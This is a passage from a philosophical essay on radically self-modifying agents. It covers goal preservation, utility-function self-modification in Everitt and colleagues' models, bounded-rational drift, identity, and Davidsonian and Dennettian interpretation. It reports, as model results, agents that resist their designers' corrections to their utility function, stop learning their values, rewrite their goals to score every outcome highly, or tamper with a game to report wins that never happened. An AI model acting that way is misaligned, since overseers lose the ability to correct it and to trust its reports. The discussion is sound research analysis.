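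The method would have to be very reliable. For an agent to have an even chance of surviving a million edits with independent risks, each edit must have less than about a seven in ten million chance of being fatal. An agent can look Lima up again if it loses its belief about the city, but after a fatal edit it can't repair anything unless something outside it holds a backup.

A better reply to the objection, though one Roden can't use, is that if the agent can still reason between edits, like the barrister with dementia, it can plan them rationally. The objection then fails because the agent isn't arational.

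Roden's own reply leaves a further problem, because the first item on the agent's Agenda, its list of what edits should achieve, is its own survival. If being an agent involves having beliefs and aims, then whether a new design would be an agent is partly a psychological question, and Roden holds that the agent can't settle such questions from a wiring plan. It could check that the new body would hold together and keep drawing power, but these are also true of things that aren't agents, such as refrigerators. Roden therefore needs either a purely structural account of agency or a reliable way to infer mental facts from structure.

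### Sixty parts in sixty places

The second objection is that choosing safe designs would take too much computation. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Roden imagines an agent with *N* parts that can go in any order in *N* places. The agent searches every arrangement for the ones it would survive. There are *N*! arrangements, or *N* × (*N* − 1) × … × 1. For 60 parts this is about 8 × 10⁸¹, more than the number of atoms in the universe. Adding a 61st part would multiply the work by 61. If the time grew with the cube of *N* instead, the extra part would add only about 5 per cent.

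Roden replies that a problem exhaustive search can't solve may still be solvable by another method. He compares the problem to one people already handle, settling on beliefs that fit together. Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt (1998) treated this as a problem of sorting claims into accepted and rejected. Some pairs of claims support each other and others conflict, and the aim is to respect as many of these links as possible. Sixty claims can be sorted in 2⁶⁰ ways, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 37 years to try them all.

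Thagard and Verbeurgt also proved that the problem is NP-hard. This means that a fast method that always found the best answer could also be used to solve a huge family of other problems quickly. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Yet people keep thousands of beliefs in reasonable order. Roden infers that our brains don't search exhaustively and that a hyperplastic agent wouldn't have to either, so its problem might be no harder than ours.

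This answers the charge of impossibility, since the objection shows only that one very bad method fails. But the comparison with belief is less reassuring than it looks. People probably don't find the *most* coherent set of beliefs, only one that is good enough, and many live for decades with beliefs that contradict each other. A similar mistake in rearranging one's own parts could be fatal. Checking how well a given set of beliefs fits together is also fairly easy, while by Rice's theorem no general method can determine how every design will behave.

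In the agent's favour, it needs only a design that works, not the best one, and its current design already works. If it considers only designs that swap two of its 60 parts, it has 1,770 to examine. It could also leave wide safety margins and reuse components that have worked before, as engineers do. All these methods make survival more likely by keeping the new design close to designs the agent already understands, so they also protect the rough correlations between structure and belief that Roden expects to fail when the agent rebuilds itself.

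Roden points out in a footnote that the self-model is part of the agent, so a complete self-model would have to include a model of itself, which would include another, and so on without end. He doesn't claim to solve this problem, but he suggests two ways out. One is to show that a self-model can be its own model, and programs that read their own source code give some reason to hope that it can. The other is to seal the self-model off from the parts that the agent modifies, but then the agent couldn't alter every part of itself, so it wouldn't be hyperplastic.

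### The pharmacy

Even if a safe route through the possible designs exists, something has to keep the agent on it. Danaher discusses a human version of this problem in *Hyperagency and the Good Life*. He defines hyperagency as a state in which we can control almost everything that makes up our agency, including our beliefs, desires, moods and dispositions, and considers whether human enhancement would make life less meaningful by bringing us closer to that state.

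One of the critics he answers, David Owens, imagines a "Pharmacy of the Future". A customer comes in because she irrationally believes her partner is cheating on her. The pharmacist offers her Credon, which would strengthen her belief that her partner is faithful, but also Libermine, which would stop her minding if he weren't, and Solox, which would make her prefer casual affairs. Owens thinks she now has more choice than she could have grounds to exercise, because to choose between the drugs she has to treat some of her attitudes as given, and the pharmacist has just told her that none of them are given.

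Danaher gives three replies. First, we are a long way from having such drugs, though he admits that this reply is somewhat hollow. Second, the customer came in wanting to keep her relationship, so she will probably take Credon, perhaps consider Libermine, and ignore Solox. Danaher likewise isn't tempted by a drug that would make him crave chocolate milk, because he doesn't crave it now. Third, Owens seems to assume that things are valuable only because somebody desires them. If some moral standards are objective, they will still apply to people who can change all their desires.

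The third reply does little to keep an agent unified. An objective standard might show what the customer ought to do, but it won't affect what she does if she has taken a pill that stops her caring about that standard. The second reply is more useful. A drug could remove her wish to keep the relationship, but she still uses that wish to decide which drug to take. This reply works less well if her present desires conflict, or if a long series of small doses changes them so gradually that she never has reason to refuse the next one.

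She is also in an easier situation than Roden's agent, because the pharmacist has labelled every drug with the belief or desire it changes, whereas Roden's agent would find only chemical formulas on the bottles.

### Judging changes by present goals

Omohundro gives a general version of Danaher's second reply. Suppose an agent wants to sail round the world and is considering an edit that would make it want to grow roses instead.

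1. It compares the futures with and without the edit.
2. It makes the comparison using the goals it has now, since it has no others yet.
3. If it makes the edit, its later self will grow roses and the voyage won't happen.
4. By its present goals, that is worse. So it doesn't make the edit.

If an agent edited itself to care about roses, its later self would be delighted with them, but this doesn't count in favour of the edit, because the present agent doesn't care about roses. Omohundro calls tendencies such as preserving one's current goals "drives" and expects them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design, unless something explicitly counteracts them.

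Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized the argument and found that whether it holds depends on the agent's design. In their model, the agent and its environment take turns. At each step, the agent chooses an action and a policy for the next step. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions given everything that has happened so far. The agent can keep its old policy by choosing it again. In a second version, the agent chooses its next utility function instead of its next policy, and its later policy is whatever is best according to that function.

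A utility function *u* gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total is

*u* at step 1 + γ × (*u* at step 2) + γ² × (*u* at step 3) + …

so the most the agent can ever score is 1/(1 − γ). The model exaggerates the agent's powers, since the agent can make any change at any time. This suits the purpose, because an agent that refrains from harmful changes under these conditions would also do so with fewer powers.

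Everitt and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an agent might calculate the value of a change.

| Agent | Which utility function scores the future? | Which policy does it expect to follow later? | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one it will have then | its present one | seeks changes that raise its scores |
| Ignorant | its present one | its present one | indifferent |
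| Realistic | its present one | whichever it will have then | avoids harmful changes |

Only the realistic agent reasons as Omohundro describes. The ignorant agent judges by its present goals but doesn't realise that modifying itself will affect what it does, so it may damage itself by accident. The hedonistic agent seeks high future scores, regardless of what they measure.

### The chess player that could always win

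Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Its utility is the reward it gets for winning. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that gives every outcome a score of 1.

In an example with invented numbers, each game is one step and scores 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. γ is 0.9, so the highest possible total is 10. If the agent leaves its utility function alone, it wins 60 per cent of its games. If it types the command, it plays the current game as usual, but after that it has no reason to prefer one move to another and wins only 5 per cent.

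- The hedonistic agent expects 0.6 × 10 = 6 if it leaves the function alone. If it types the command, it expects a score of 1 for every game, or 10 altogether. It types the command.
- The ignorant agent counts real wins but thinks it will go on playing as it does now. It expects 6 either way, and may or may not type the command.
- The realistic agent also counts real wins, but knows how it will play afterwards. If it types the command, it expects 0.6 from the current game and 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 from the later ones. That makes 1.05, which is much less than 6, so it leaves the function alone.

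The realistic agent understands that its later self would be content after the change. It declines for the same reason most people would decline a pill that made them happy about the death of their children.

The general theorem concerns an agent that starts with the best possible policy by the realistic calculation. Let Q₁(*h*, *a*) be the value of taking action *a* after history *h*, scored by the *original* utility function. If π₁ is the agent's first policy and πₜ is the one it has at step *t*, then for every history *h* that it actually reaches:

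Q₁(*h*, πₜ(*h*)) = Q₁(*h*, π₁(*h*)).

However often the agent has rewritten itself, its choices are as good by its original goals as those its first policy would have made. The proof is by contradiction. If the agent installed a policy that would choose worse after something it might observe next, keeping the old policy would have done at least as well in every case and better in that one. Installing the new policy would then have been a mistake, which an agent that chooses optimally can't make.

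Under the theorem, the agent can still change itself. It may install a program that does the same things faster, or one that would act badly only in situations that will never arise. It may also tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened, because that changes what the agent observes and not what it wants. Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well by their original goals, since that is what the realistic calculation measures. The more informative result is that an equally clever agent with a hedonistic calculation would give up its goals at the first opportunity.

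The theorem also assumes that the agent's beliefs about the world and its utility function don't depend on which changes it has made to itself. This excludes some cases in which an agent would do well to change its goals. Suppose pirates can read the sailing agent's goals, and threaten to sink any ship whose agent would rather pay a ransom than sink. If the agent changes its goals so that it would rather sink than pay, the pirates will leave it alone and the voyage will be safer. The agent therefore has a reason, based on its present goals, to change them.

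Protecting one's goals also has drawbacks. A realistic agent will resist its designers if they try to correct a mistake in its utility function. If they meant it to learn its values gradually, it will prefer to rewrite itself to stop learning. Everitt and colleagues add that it may stop exploring if exploration lowers its expected utility.

### Small mistakes

Real agents don't always choose the best available action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, took over Everitt's model and added several kinds of imperfection. The most damaging is imperfect choice. They allow the agent to choose any course of action whose total value is within a small amount ε of the best, and work out how badly it might be doing by step *t*. Measured from that step onwards, the expected loss can be as large as the smaller of

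ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ).

The second quantity is everything the agent could possibly gain. The first grows exponentially because of discounting. A loss of size δ at step *t* counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start, so an agent that tolerates an error of ε now can accept an enormous loss later. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, a thousandth of the possible total, the bound rises like this:

| Step | Largest expected loss from then on, out of a possible 10 |
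|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 |

Tětek and colleagues show that losses can come close to this bound. In their construction, each policy installs the next one in a fixed series. With these numbers, the agent would do everything right for 66 steps and everything wrong from the 67th onwards. Judged from the start, these later failures lower the plan's value by slightly less than 0.01, which is within the permitted error. A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly. If γ is 0.99 and ε is again a thousandth of the possible total, the loss isn't complete until about step 689.

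An agent that can't modify itself avoids this decline because the model assumes that its errors stay within ε at every step. The comparison therefore depends on that agent's judgment staying as good as it was at the start, which is reasonable to assume for a machine whose program never changes. We can't assume the same of a self-modifying agent, because each version can choose how the next will judge.

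Faulty knowledge does much less harm than faulty choice. Suppose the agent always chooses perfectly by its own standards, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step. It loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however long it has been rewriting itself. If instead its probabilities for what it will observe next are wrong by up to 0.01, it loses at most about 1.65. Self-modification also adds nothing to the loss if the agent discounts the future too heavily. In each case the agent accepts only successors that are ideal by its slightly mistaken standards, so it passes the mistake on without making it larger.

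These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly. They assume that the agent can modify itself without limit, that nobody corrects it from outside, and that each error has a fixed maximum size. Large errors might be rare in practice. An agent that really cares less about the distant future loses almost nothing by its own standards. The result matters more if the discounting is only a way to make planning easier.

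Even so, the result weakens the idea that goal preservation would keep Roden's agent intact. A perfect judge of edits can protect its goals forever, but even a very good one has no such guarantee. Roden's agent would be a poor judge because it can't predict what its edits will do to its mind.

### What the models take for granted

In these models, the agent's utility function, its beliefs and its policy are separate mathematical objects. The agent can replace its utility function and leave everything else as it was. It also knows exactly which function it is installing. Everitt and colleagues say that future work should relax this last assumption, so that the agent has to learn what its changes do.

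The models don't let the agent edit its beliefs. It can edit its policy or utility function, but these edits don't change its expectations about the results of its actions. Everitt and colleagues think this is reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. But it means the models exclude Roden's central worry, that an edit might remove a belief. They also exclude edits that make the agent worse at predicting the results of its next edit.

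Holists about the mind would doubt that one could swap goals so cleanly. Ana's wish to see her brother involves beliefs about who he is, what a hospital is and what a visit would mean to him. If an edit changed enough of those beliefs, it would be unclear whether she still had the same wish.

Omohundro partly answers this by arguing that self-improving systems will make their goals separate and readable. In the talk published by Self-Aware Systems, he imagines a chess-playing system that is also asked to play checkers. To choose between the games, it needs to know how much each matters. A utility function settles this by giving every outcome a number. An agent that wrote down such a function could then protect it through later edits.

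But writing down a utility function is itself a self-modification, and the agent has to get it right without already having one to check it against. If the agent leaves out something it cares about only rarely, its successors will preserve the omission. An agent like Ana might have no definite ranking of all outcomes to write down.

It is also too easy to find a utility function that fits an agent. Everitt and colleagues point out that any policy is optimal under a function that assigns the highest utility to following that policy. For example, an agent that twitches at random maximises the utility of twitching in exactly that way. Such a function is useless for prediction, because nobody could write it down without already knowing everything the agent will do. A claim about what an agent wants helps to predict its actions only if the claim is much shorter than a list of them, as "it is trying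 to win" is for a chess player.

### With a core or without one

Roden now faces a dilemma. Suppose something in the agent lasts through all its edits and guides them, such as a goal and a habit of judging changes by it. Then we can predict, in terms of belief and desire, that the agent will keep wanting the voyage to succeed and will reject edits that would spoil the voyage. It will also tend to keep true beliefs about winds and currents, or regain them if it loses them, since it can't sail without them. The concepts of belief and desire therefore still have some use, even though the agent's opinions about Peru may come and go.

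If instead nothing of this kind lasts, nothing steers the agent away from the many arrangements of its parts that don't work. It might survive for a while by luck, but its survival becomes less likely the more it changes.

The realistic chess player has no protected core. It could replace its utility function at any moment by typing one command, and it doesn't because it can see that it would win fewer games. Roden might dismiss the first kind of agent as not hyperplastic on the ground that it has a protected core, but that objection would not apply to the chess player. An agent can therefore meet Roden's definition, which concerns what it *can* change, and still be predictable in its aims.

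Roden has a better answer: the core might be purely structural. The agent might keep only a reliable routine that rejects any edit likely to stop the agent working. Calling this a desire to survive would add little, as it would for a thermostat. This seems possible, and it would leave Roden with most of what he wants. The problem is that the routine has to recognise a working agent from its structure, which brings back the difficulty about the refrigerator. The routine would also have to stay reliable as it approved changes to itself, because if it approved a slightly worse version of itself a thousand times, it might end up approving anything.

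Or the core might change gradually. A club can replace all its members over fifty years without having a meeting at which most people are strangers. Similarly, each version of the agent might share most of its aims with the version before, even if the first and the thousandth shared none. We could then use belief and desire to predict its near future but not its distant future. Omohundro's argument counts against this, because an agent that foresaw the drift would try to stop it, though Tětek's result shows why the attempt might fail.

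A third possibility is that many agents change at random and most perish. Bacteria survive as a group this way, without a plan or a goal to protect. This would suit Roden's wider interest in the descendants of human beings, who might become very strange this way. But then the lineage lasts rather than any particular agent, and an agent that expects to perish has no reason to take part.

So the dilemma means that Roden needs a rather unusual agent, one that is stable enough to avoid destroying itself but not stable in any way that makes it useful to talk about its aims. The dilemma doesn't prove that a hyperplastic agent must be intelligible.

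### The same agent as before

It may be unclear what it means for the agent to last. Perrier (2026, under review) argues in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that a system able to edit the tests by which it recognises itself has no unconditional identity over time. He represents the system with three operations on its possible states.

- U updates the system.
- D applies the tests by which the system tells its own features apart.
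- R produces its description of itself.

He then looks for a way to sort the states that could serve as a standard of identity. The simplest sorting has two classes, and an operation respects it if it never moves the system from one class to the other. A sorting that all three operations respect would give the system an identity that doesn't depend on anyone's point of view.

If the update U changes the tests D, the result depends on whether the system updates or tests first, so UD and DU are different. Perrier proves that this difference usually carries over to the system's self-description, R. If the system builds R from D and operations whose order relative to U doesn't matter, then UR − RU is a sum of terms that each contain UD − DU. Unless these terms cancel or vanish, describing itself and then updating gives a different result from updating and then describing itself. Any standard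 that U and D both respect must also respect UD − DU, and Perrier argues that a standard chosen without regard to this will generally fail.

Suppose an agent has two possible designs, G and H. Its update swaps them, and only G passes its test. Starting in G, the agent passes if it tests itself before updating but fails if it updates first. The only sorting compatible with the update puts G and H in the same class, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Now add a third state in which the ship has sunk and the update has no effect. The division between "afloat" and "sunk" is compatible with both the update and the test, so it gives the agent a lasting standard, though a crude one.

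Perrier's algebra allows for such cases. He treats them as exceptions because most possible standards aren't like this. But people choose standards of identity that last, rather than picking them at random, and an agent could do the same. His result also applies only to systems whose self-description depends on the tests in the way he specifies.

His conclusion is more convincing for finer standards than "afloat". Suppose that on Monday an agent's test for whether it is still the same agent is whether it has kept its goals. On Tuesday, one edit changes its goals and makes keeping its memories the test instead. It is now a different agent by Monday's test but the same one by Tuesday's. Perrier thinks such verdicts depend on which part of the system one chooses to hold fixed, and that the system can't justify this choice from within. If it splits into two copies that both pass, only a rule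 from outside can settle which is the original. Humans can fall back on the continuity of their living bodies, which they can't rewrite by thinking.

Goal preservation partly avoids this problem. Everitt's realistic agent judges a successor only by whether it will win chess games, so it doesn't need to determine whether the successor will be the same agent. It would rate an unrelated agent that played equally well just as highly.

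Roden's agent can't be so indifferent, because the first entry on its Agenda is its own survival. If it can edit the test for survival, it can guarantee that it passes by letting anything count as survival, even ending up as a pile of scrap. The chess player's command to make every game a win works the same way. The agent has a reason to refuse the edit only if it judges the new test by its current one.

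## Can others interpret or predict such an agent?

A harbour master who can't see the sailing agent's wiring plan can still use its movements, its radio messages and the weather to try to work out where it wants to go and what it believes about the tide. People understand their neighbours from similar evidence. So even if the agent can't infer its beliefs from its structure, someone else might infer them from its behaviour. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett gave the two best-known accounts of how people do this.

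### Starting from nothing

Davidson asks how someone could understand a speaker without already knowing anything about the speaker's beliefs or language, a task he calls radical interpretation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* entry, this is difficult because the interpreter needs to know the speaker's beliefs to work out what the words mean, and needs to know what the words mean to work out the beliefs.

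People solve small versions of this problem all the time. Ketches and yawls are two-masted boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, imagines that a ketch sails by and your companion calls it a handsome yawl. He may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl. But if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" differently from you. You reinterpret his word so that you can still attribute sensible beliefs to him.

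A radical interpreter has to do this for a whole language.

1. She notes which sentences the speaker accepts as true, and when.
2. She assumes that most of them are true. If the speaker makes the same sounds whenever a boat enters the harbour, they probably mean that a boat is coming in.
3. She uses these guesses about meaning to work out more of the speaker's beliefs.
4. When something doesn't fit, she changes her account of the words or of the beliefs, whichever makes better sense of the speaker as a whole.
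5. She goes back over her earlier guesses, and carries on until new remarks hardly change the account.

Steps 2 and 4 apply the principle of charity, which holds that a speaker's beliefs must mostly be true and fit together. Davidson writes, "Charity is forced on us." Until the interpreter has matched many of the speaker's sentences with her own, she has no way to show that the speaker has made a mistake.

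Two interpreters may reach different accounts that make equally good sense of everything the speaker does. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson thinks that in such a case there is no fact about which account is correct, not that the interpreters lack the evidence to find it. They also have no neutral standard to appeal to. In *Indeterminism and Antirealism*, Davidson points out that two people can agree on the properties of numbers before they measure anything, but they can't agree beforehand on how to interpret sentences, because reaching that agreement already requires interpretation. The harbour master therefore has to rely on his own idea of what makes sense. If an edit has moved the agent's standards away from his, he has no independent way to measure how far.

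### The intentional stance

Dennett's method is closer to what people ordinarily do. Byrne explains it in *Interpretivism* with the example of a chess computer. Someone could try to predict the computer's moves from its physical make-up (Dennett's "physical stance") or from its design (his "design stance"), but such machines are too complicated for either to help much in practice. So people adopt the "intentional stance" and treat the computer as an opponent with beliefs and desires.

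Jago, in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, quotes Dennett's instructions, which the harbour master could follow like this:

1. Treat the agent as rational.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose. It has a weather radio, so it ought to believe that a storm is coming.
3. Work out in the same way what it ought to want. It ought to want to stay afloat.
4. Predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires. It will make for shelter.

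Dennett holds that being reliably predictable by this method is all there is to having beliefs, but Davidson disagrees. In "Rational Animals", he imagines someone who can explain the movements of a heat-seeking missile only by supposing that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. This person may have good grounds for the supposition, but it is false, because the missile lacks the rich range of behaviour that a thinking creature must have.

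In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett explains in what sense beliefs are real. He prints several 900-dot pictures in which a program drew the same row of black squares with different amounts of random noise. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than a list of all the dots. With 1 per cent noise, one can write "black squares, except for these dots", and the exceptions take about 70 bits to record, compared with 900 for the full list. With 10 per cent noise they take about 420 bits. With 50 per cent noise they take all 900, and no pattern remains. Saying that an agent "wants to sail round the world" is likewise a short description that fits thousands of its separate choices, with some exceptions.

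Jago sees a problem with assuming that agents are rational. A perfectly rational student would believe everything that follows from the axioms, and so get full marks in every logic exam. Dennett advises starting with perfect rationality and revising downwards, but Jago argues that nobody has a good method for doing this. One proposal, based on work by Jaakko Hintikka, gives each person a single number for how deeply a statement can nest "every" and "some" before they lose track. But a mathematician who has spent months on one theorem can handle far more complexity there than in a neighbouring field. The problem is worse for a self-modifying agent, because an edit could change how well it reasons about tides without affecting how well it plays chess.

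Neither method requires the agent to be perfectly rational. Davidson allows for many irrational beliefs and actions, provided they occur against a background of rational ones. But both methods require observing the agent over time. Davidson's interpreter has to hear the same sounds on several occasions, and the sounds have to mean roughly the same thing each time. Dennett's pattern has to cover enough choices that a description of it is shorter than a list of them.

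### How long must a desire last?

An example invented for this report shows roughly how much stability this requires. Suppose the harbour master knows that the agent wants to reach either a northern port or a southern one. At each junction, an agent that wants the northern port turns north with probability 0.8, and one that wants the southern port turns north with probability 0.2. If the two desires seem equally likely at first, one turn north makes the odds 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, in favour of the northern port. Each further turn north multiplies the odds by 4, so three turns north in a row make them 64 to 1.

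Now suppose that before each new choice, there is some chance that an edit swaps one desire for the other. The harbour master knows this chance but doesn't see the edits.

| Chance of a swap before each choice | Odds on the northern port after three turns north | Probability that the next turn is north |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 to 1 | 0.79 |
| 0.01 | 53 to 1 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 20 to 1 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 9 to 1 | 0.62 |
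| 0.5 | 4 to 1 | 0.50 |

An agent that changes its desire about once in 100 choices is almost as easy to interpret and predict as one that never does. Others cannot predict an agent that changes its desire, on average, at every second choice. Its latest choice is some evidence of what it wanted at that moment, but no evidence of what it will do next.

Real interpreters have to consider more than two desires. If wanting to reach the northern port starts as one of about a thousand possible desires, and each turn north counts equally against all the others, an interpreter needs to see five turns north to reach even odds that the agent wants to reach that port, and eight to reach odds of about 65 to 1.

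The calculation uses the number of choices an agent makes before its desire changes, not the time that passes. Byrne imagines an ideal interpreter who films her subject with hidden cameras and studies the films at home. Speed alone wouldn't stop her from interpreting an agent that acted a thousand times faster than a person, because she could slow the film down. But slowing the film wouldn't give her more choices to observe before the agent's desire changed. Regular changes wouldn't stop her either. If the agent swapped desires after every second choice, she could learn the schedule and use it.

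### Roden's case for uninterpretability

Roden concludes that neither humans nor other hyperplastic agents could interpret a hyperplastic agent, because radical interpretation depends on the principle of charity, which is framed in terms of beliefs and desires.

This argument has a gap. Charity requires the *interpreter* to use the concept of belief, but Roden has argued only that the *agent* would have no use for it. Davidson would close the gap by arguing, as he does in "Rational Animals", that nothing can have beliefs unless it has the concept of belief. If he believes there is a coin in his pocket and then finds the pocket empty, he is surprised. Being surprised involves noticing that his earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. Davidson thinks that any creature with a general stock of beliefs must be open to surprises of this kind. He also thinks that a creature must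 be able to interpret others in order to think at all.

If Davidson is right, an agent that really gave up the concept of belief would have no beliefs, and there would be nothing for the harbour master to interpret. This would give Roden his conclusion, but his argument would no longer describe the agent it began with, which has beliefs and can't tell whether it will keep them. Davidson also admits that his reasoning can be challenged at several points. An agent that finds its log disagrees with its present answers, and concludes that it used to believe something else, would show the kind of surprise he has in mind.

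Roden has a better case if he relies on instability instead. Davidson thinks thought depends on two creatures reacting in similar ways to the same things, such as wolves, and to each other. Only another creature's reactions provide a basis for judging a reaction wrong. If two hyperplastic agents kept editing how they sort animals, their reactions might soon stop matching, and neither could correct the other.

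But Davidson also observes that no two people speak exactly the same language, and that everyone's language keeps changing. Listeners adjust to new words and odd uses, mostly without noticing, because they understand nearly everything else. Interpretation can therefore still work through a great deal of change, if the change comes in small enough steps. Two hyperplastic agents could also announce their edits, or agree to leave certain parts of themselves alone until they had finished talking, which people can't do. Roden's conclusion seems right for agents that make large, frequent and unannounced changes to what they want and mean, but his definition of hyperplastic agents also includes many that don't change in this way.

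### When improvement seems to destroy an agent

In his 2025 chapter, Roden uses uninterpretability to argue that there is a problem with our idea of agency. He takes from Davidson what he calls the Observability Assumption, that in favourable circumstances an observer can tell what an agent believes, wants and intends. This conflicts with a principle of his own, Recursive Improvement, which holds that if you enhance the agency of any agent, the result is also an agent.

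1. Somebody enhances a person's agency, again and again, until she can edit every part of herself.
2. By Recursive Improvement, she is still an agent.
3. Nobody could tell what she believes or wants, even in favourable circumstances.
4. By the Observability Assumption, she is not an agent.

Roden claims only that Recursive Improvement is no worse a hunch than Davidson's assumption. He infers that if both belong to our core understanding of agency, that understanding is incoherent and can't limit what kinds of agent there might be.

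One could avoid the contradiction by denying step 1. Recursive Improvement is hard to doubt if "enhance" means giving an agent more agency, but then it is an open question whether the power to edit everything is an enhancement. Being able to remove the steering wheel at speed gives a driver another option, but may not make them a better driver. One could also deny step 3, since an enhanced person might edit herself rarely, and a long pause between edits would count as favourable circumstances.

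Roden reads Davidson's "observer" as a human observer and calls the assumption anthropocentric. Davidson doesn't say "human" in that sentence, though Byrne also describes the ideal interpreter in such theories as an idealised human being. The reading matters because something cleverer might be able to interpret an agent that is too complicated for people. Roden himself argues in *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis* that Davidson's objections show at most that alien minds must be interpretable in principle, not necessarily by us. He adds that people might come to understand such minds by connecting themselves to new cognitive technology. On that view, the enhanced person could satisfy both principles.

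Davidson denies that his assumption makes thoughts depend on anyone checking them. The assumption doesn't specify what evidence would settle whether someone has a given thought, and he accepts that people normally know their own thoughts without evidence.

### Is an uninterpretable thing an agent at all?

A critic could accept everything Roden says about interpretation and conclude that hyperplastic agents are impossible, because something that nobody could interpret wouldn't be an agent. Roden calls this objection agency-elimination. It gets much of its force from *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, where Davidson considers a short argument that any evidence that an activity was impossible to interpret would equally be evidence that it wasn't speech.

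Davidson thinks the conclusion is true but needs a proper argument. To count as a language we couldn't translate, a set of sentences would have to be largely true and yet untranslatable. Alfred Tarski required a theory of truth for German, written in English, to imply statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white." The words after "if and only if" translate the German sentence. Davidson argues that we have no grasp of truth in a language apart from such translations, and so can't make sense of sentences being "largely true but untranslatable".

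Davidson also considers a chain of languages, in which we might translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians might translate Plutonian into Saturnian, although nobody could translate Plutonian into English. He replies that we would first have to recognise that the Saturnian was translating. If the Saturnian told us so and we couldn't make sense of the result, we would begin to doubt that we had understood him.

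Recursive Improvement leads to a similar chain, in which each version of an agent is close enough to the one before to understand it, but we cannot understand the last. Davidson's doubt applies if we meet only the last version and hear from an intermediate one that the last is an agent. The doubt is weaker if we have watched the whole series, because an interpreter who follows a language as it changes, a few words at a time, may come to understand one she could never have learned from scratch.

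Davidson concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that others had beliefs radically different from ours. It doesn't obviously follow that no creatures have such beliefs, unless an interpreter could discover everything there is to a creature's having beliefs. Davidson accepts something close to that assumption, but Roden doesn't.

In his 2025 chapter, Roden sets the agency-elimination objection aside because, he says, it assumes that our concept of agency is coherent, which he disputes. His 2018 article replies at more length by comparing two positions, which he names Scylla and Charybdis. Scylla is the view that there can be agents we couldn't recognise, while Charybdis is the view that it is absurd for a concept to apply to things nobody could apply it to. Roden argues that siding with Charybdis doesn't help, because being interpretable means being interpretable by somebody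 competent, and the theory doesn't explain what makes an interpreter competent, or even an agent in the first place.

Byrne notices the same feature but is less troubled by it. A theory that links having a belief to what an ideal interpreter would say presupposes that the interpreter has beliefs, so it can't explain what belief ultimately consists in, but the link could still hold. Roden's reply therefore counts against using interpretability to explain agency, but leaves open whether every agent is interpretable.

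He could also say that a thing can be an agent without beliefs. The 2018 article starts with a thin notion of agency, which requires only that a system maintains itself and can exploit its surroundings to survive. The harbour master could find out that a vessel keeps itself repaired and supplied without having any idea what it believes. But Roden later doubts even this notion, since nothing in a hyperplastic agent need stay constant except its power to change. He had used agency to explain why hulks, ruins and discarded mobile phones don't count as posthuman. Without some notion of agency he can't exclude them, and he accepts that his theory then gives no principled way to recognise posthumans.

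### What behaviour leaves open

Even if the agent never changed and the harbour master could observe how it behaves in every possible situation, he couldn't deduce what it wants. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They divide an agent into a reward function *R*, which scores what happens, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, where *p*(*R*) = π. If the agent always turns north, at least three pairs of planner and reward function fit that behaviour.

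- It wants to go north and plans perfectly.
- It wants to go south and always does the opposite of what would get it there.
- It wants nothing in particular, and its planner turns north whatever the rewards are.

All three explanations predict the same behaviour everywhere, so more observation can't distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't reject the strange ones for being complicated either. Let K(*x*) be the length of the shortest computer program that produces *x*.

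1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can work out the behaviour by running one on the other. So K(π) ≤ K(*p*, *R*) + a constant.
2. Anyone who has the behaviour can write down an agent that plans perfectly and wants only to behave in exactly that way. This takes a few more lines of program, so K(that agent) ≤ K(π) + a constant.
3. Therefore this explanation is never more than a fixed amount longer than the simplest explanation there is.

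Each of the strange explanations is about as simple as the behaviour itself. The true explanation may well be longer, since it has to specify what the agent wants and where its reasoning goes wrong. To choose between these explanations, the observer must assume something about how rational the agent is, and can't derive this assumption from the behaviour. Charity is an assumption of this kind, so the theorem supports Davidson's claim that interpreters can't do without it.

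The ambiguity is harmless to an observer who only wants to predict an unchanging agent, but it matters once the agent edits itself. Suppose the agent replaces its planner with a perfect one and keeps its reward function. It will keep turning north if it wanted to go north all along, but it will turn south if it wanted to go south and its old planner worked against that goal. The harbour master's assumption about the earlier version's rationality also has to hold for the edited one.

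### Measuring how far a goal explains behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott, James Fox, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt try to measure how much a goal helps to predict a system. They build on Dennett's idea that having goals means being predictable from them. For each level of success at a given goal, they consider the most random policy that achieves it. They then pick the policy that best predicts what the system does, and measure how much better it predicts than random guessing.

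In the harbour example with a fixed desire for the northern port, the best such policy turns north with probability 0.8. Its advantage over guessing is

0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits per choice.

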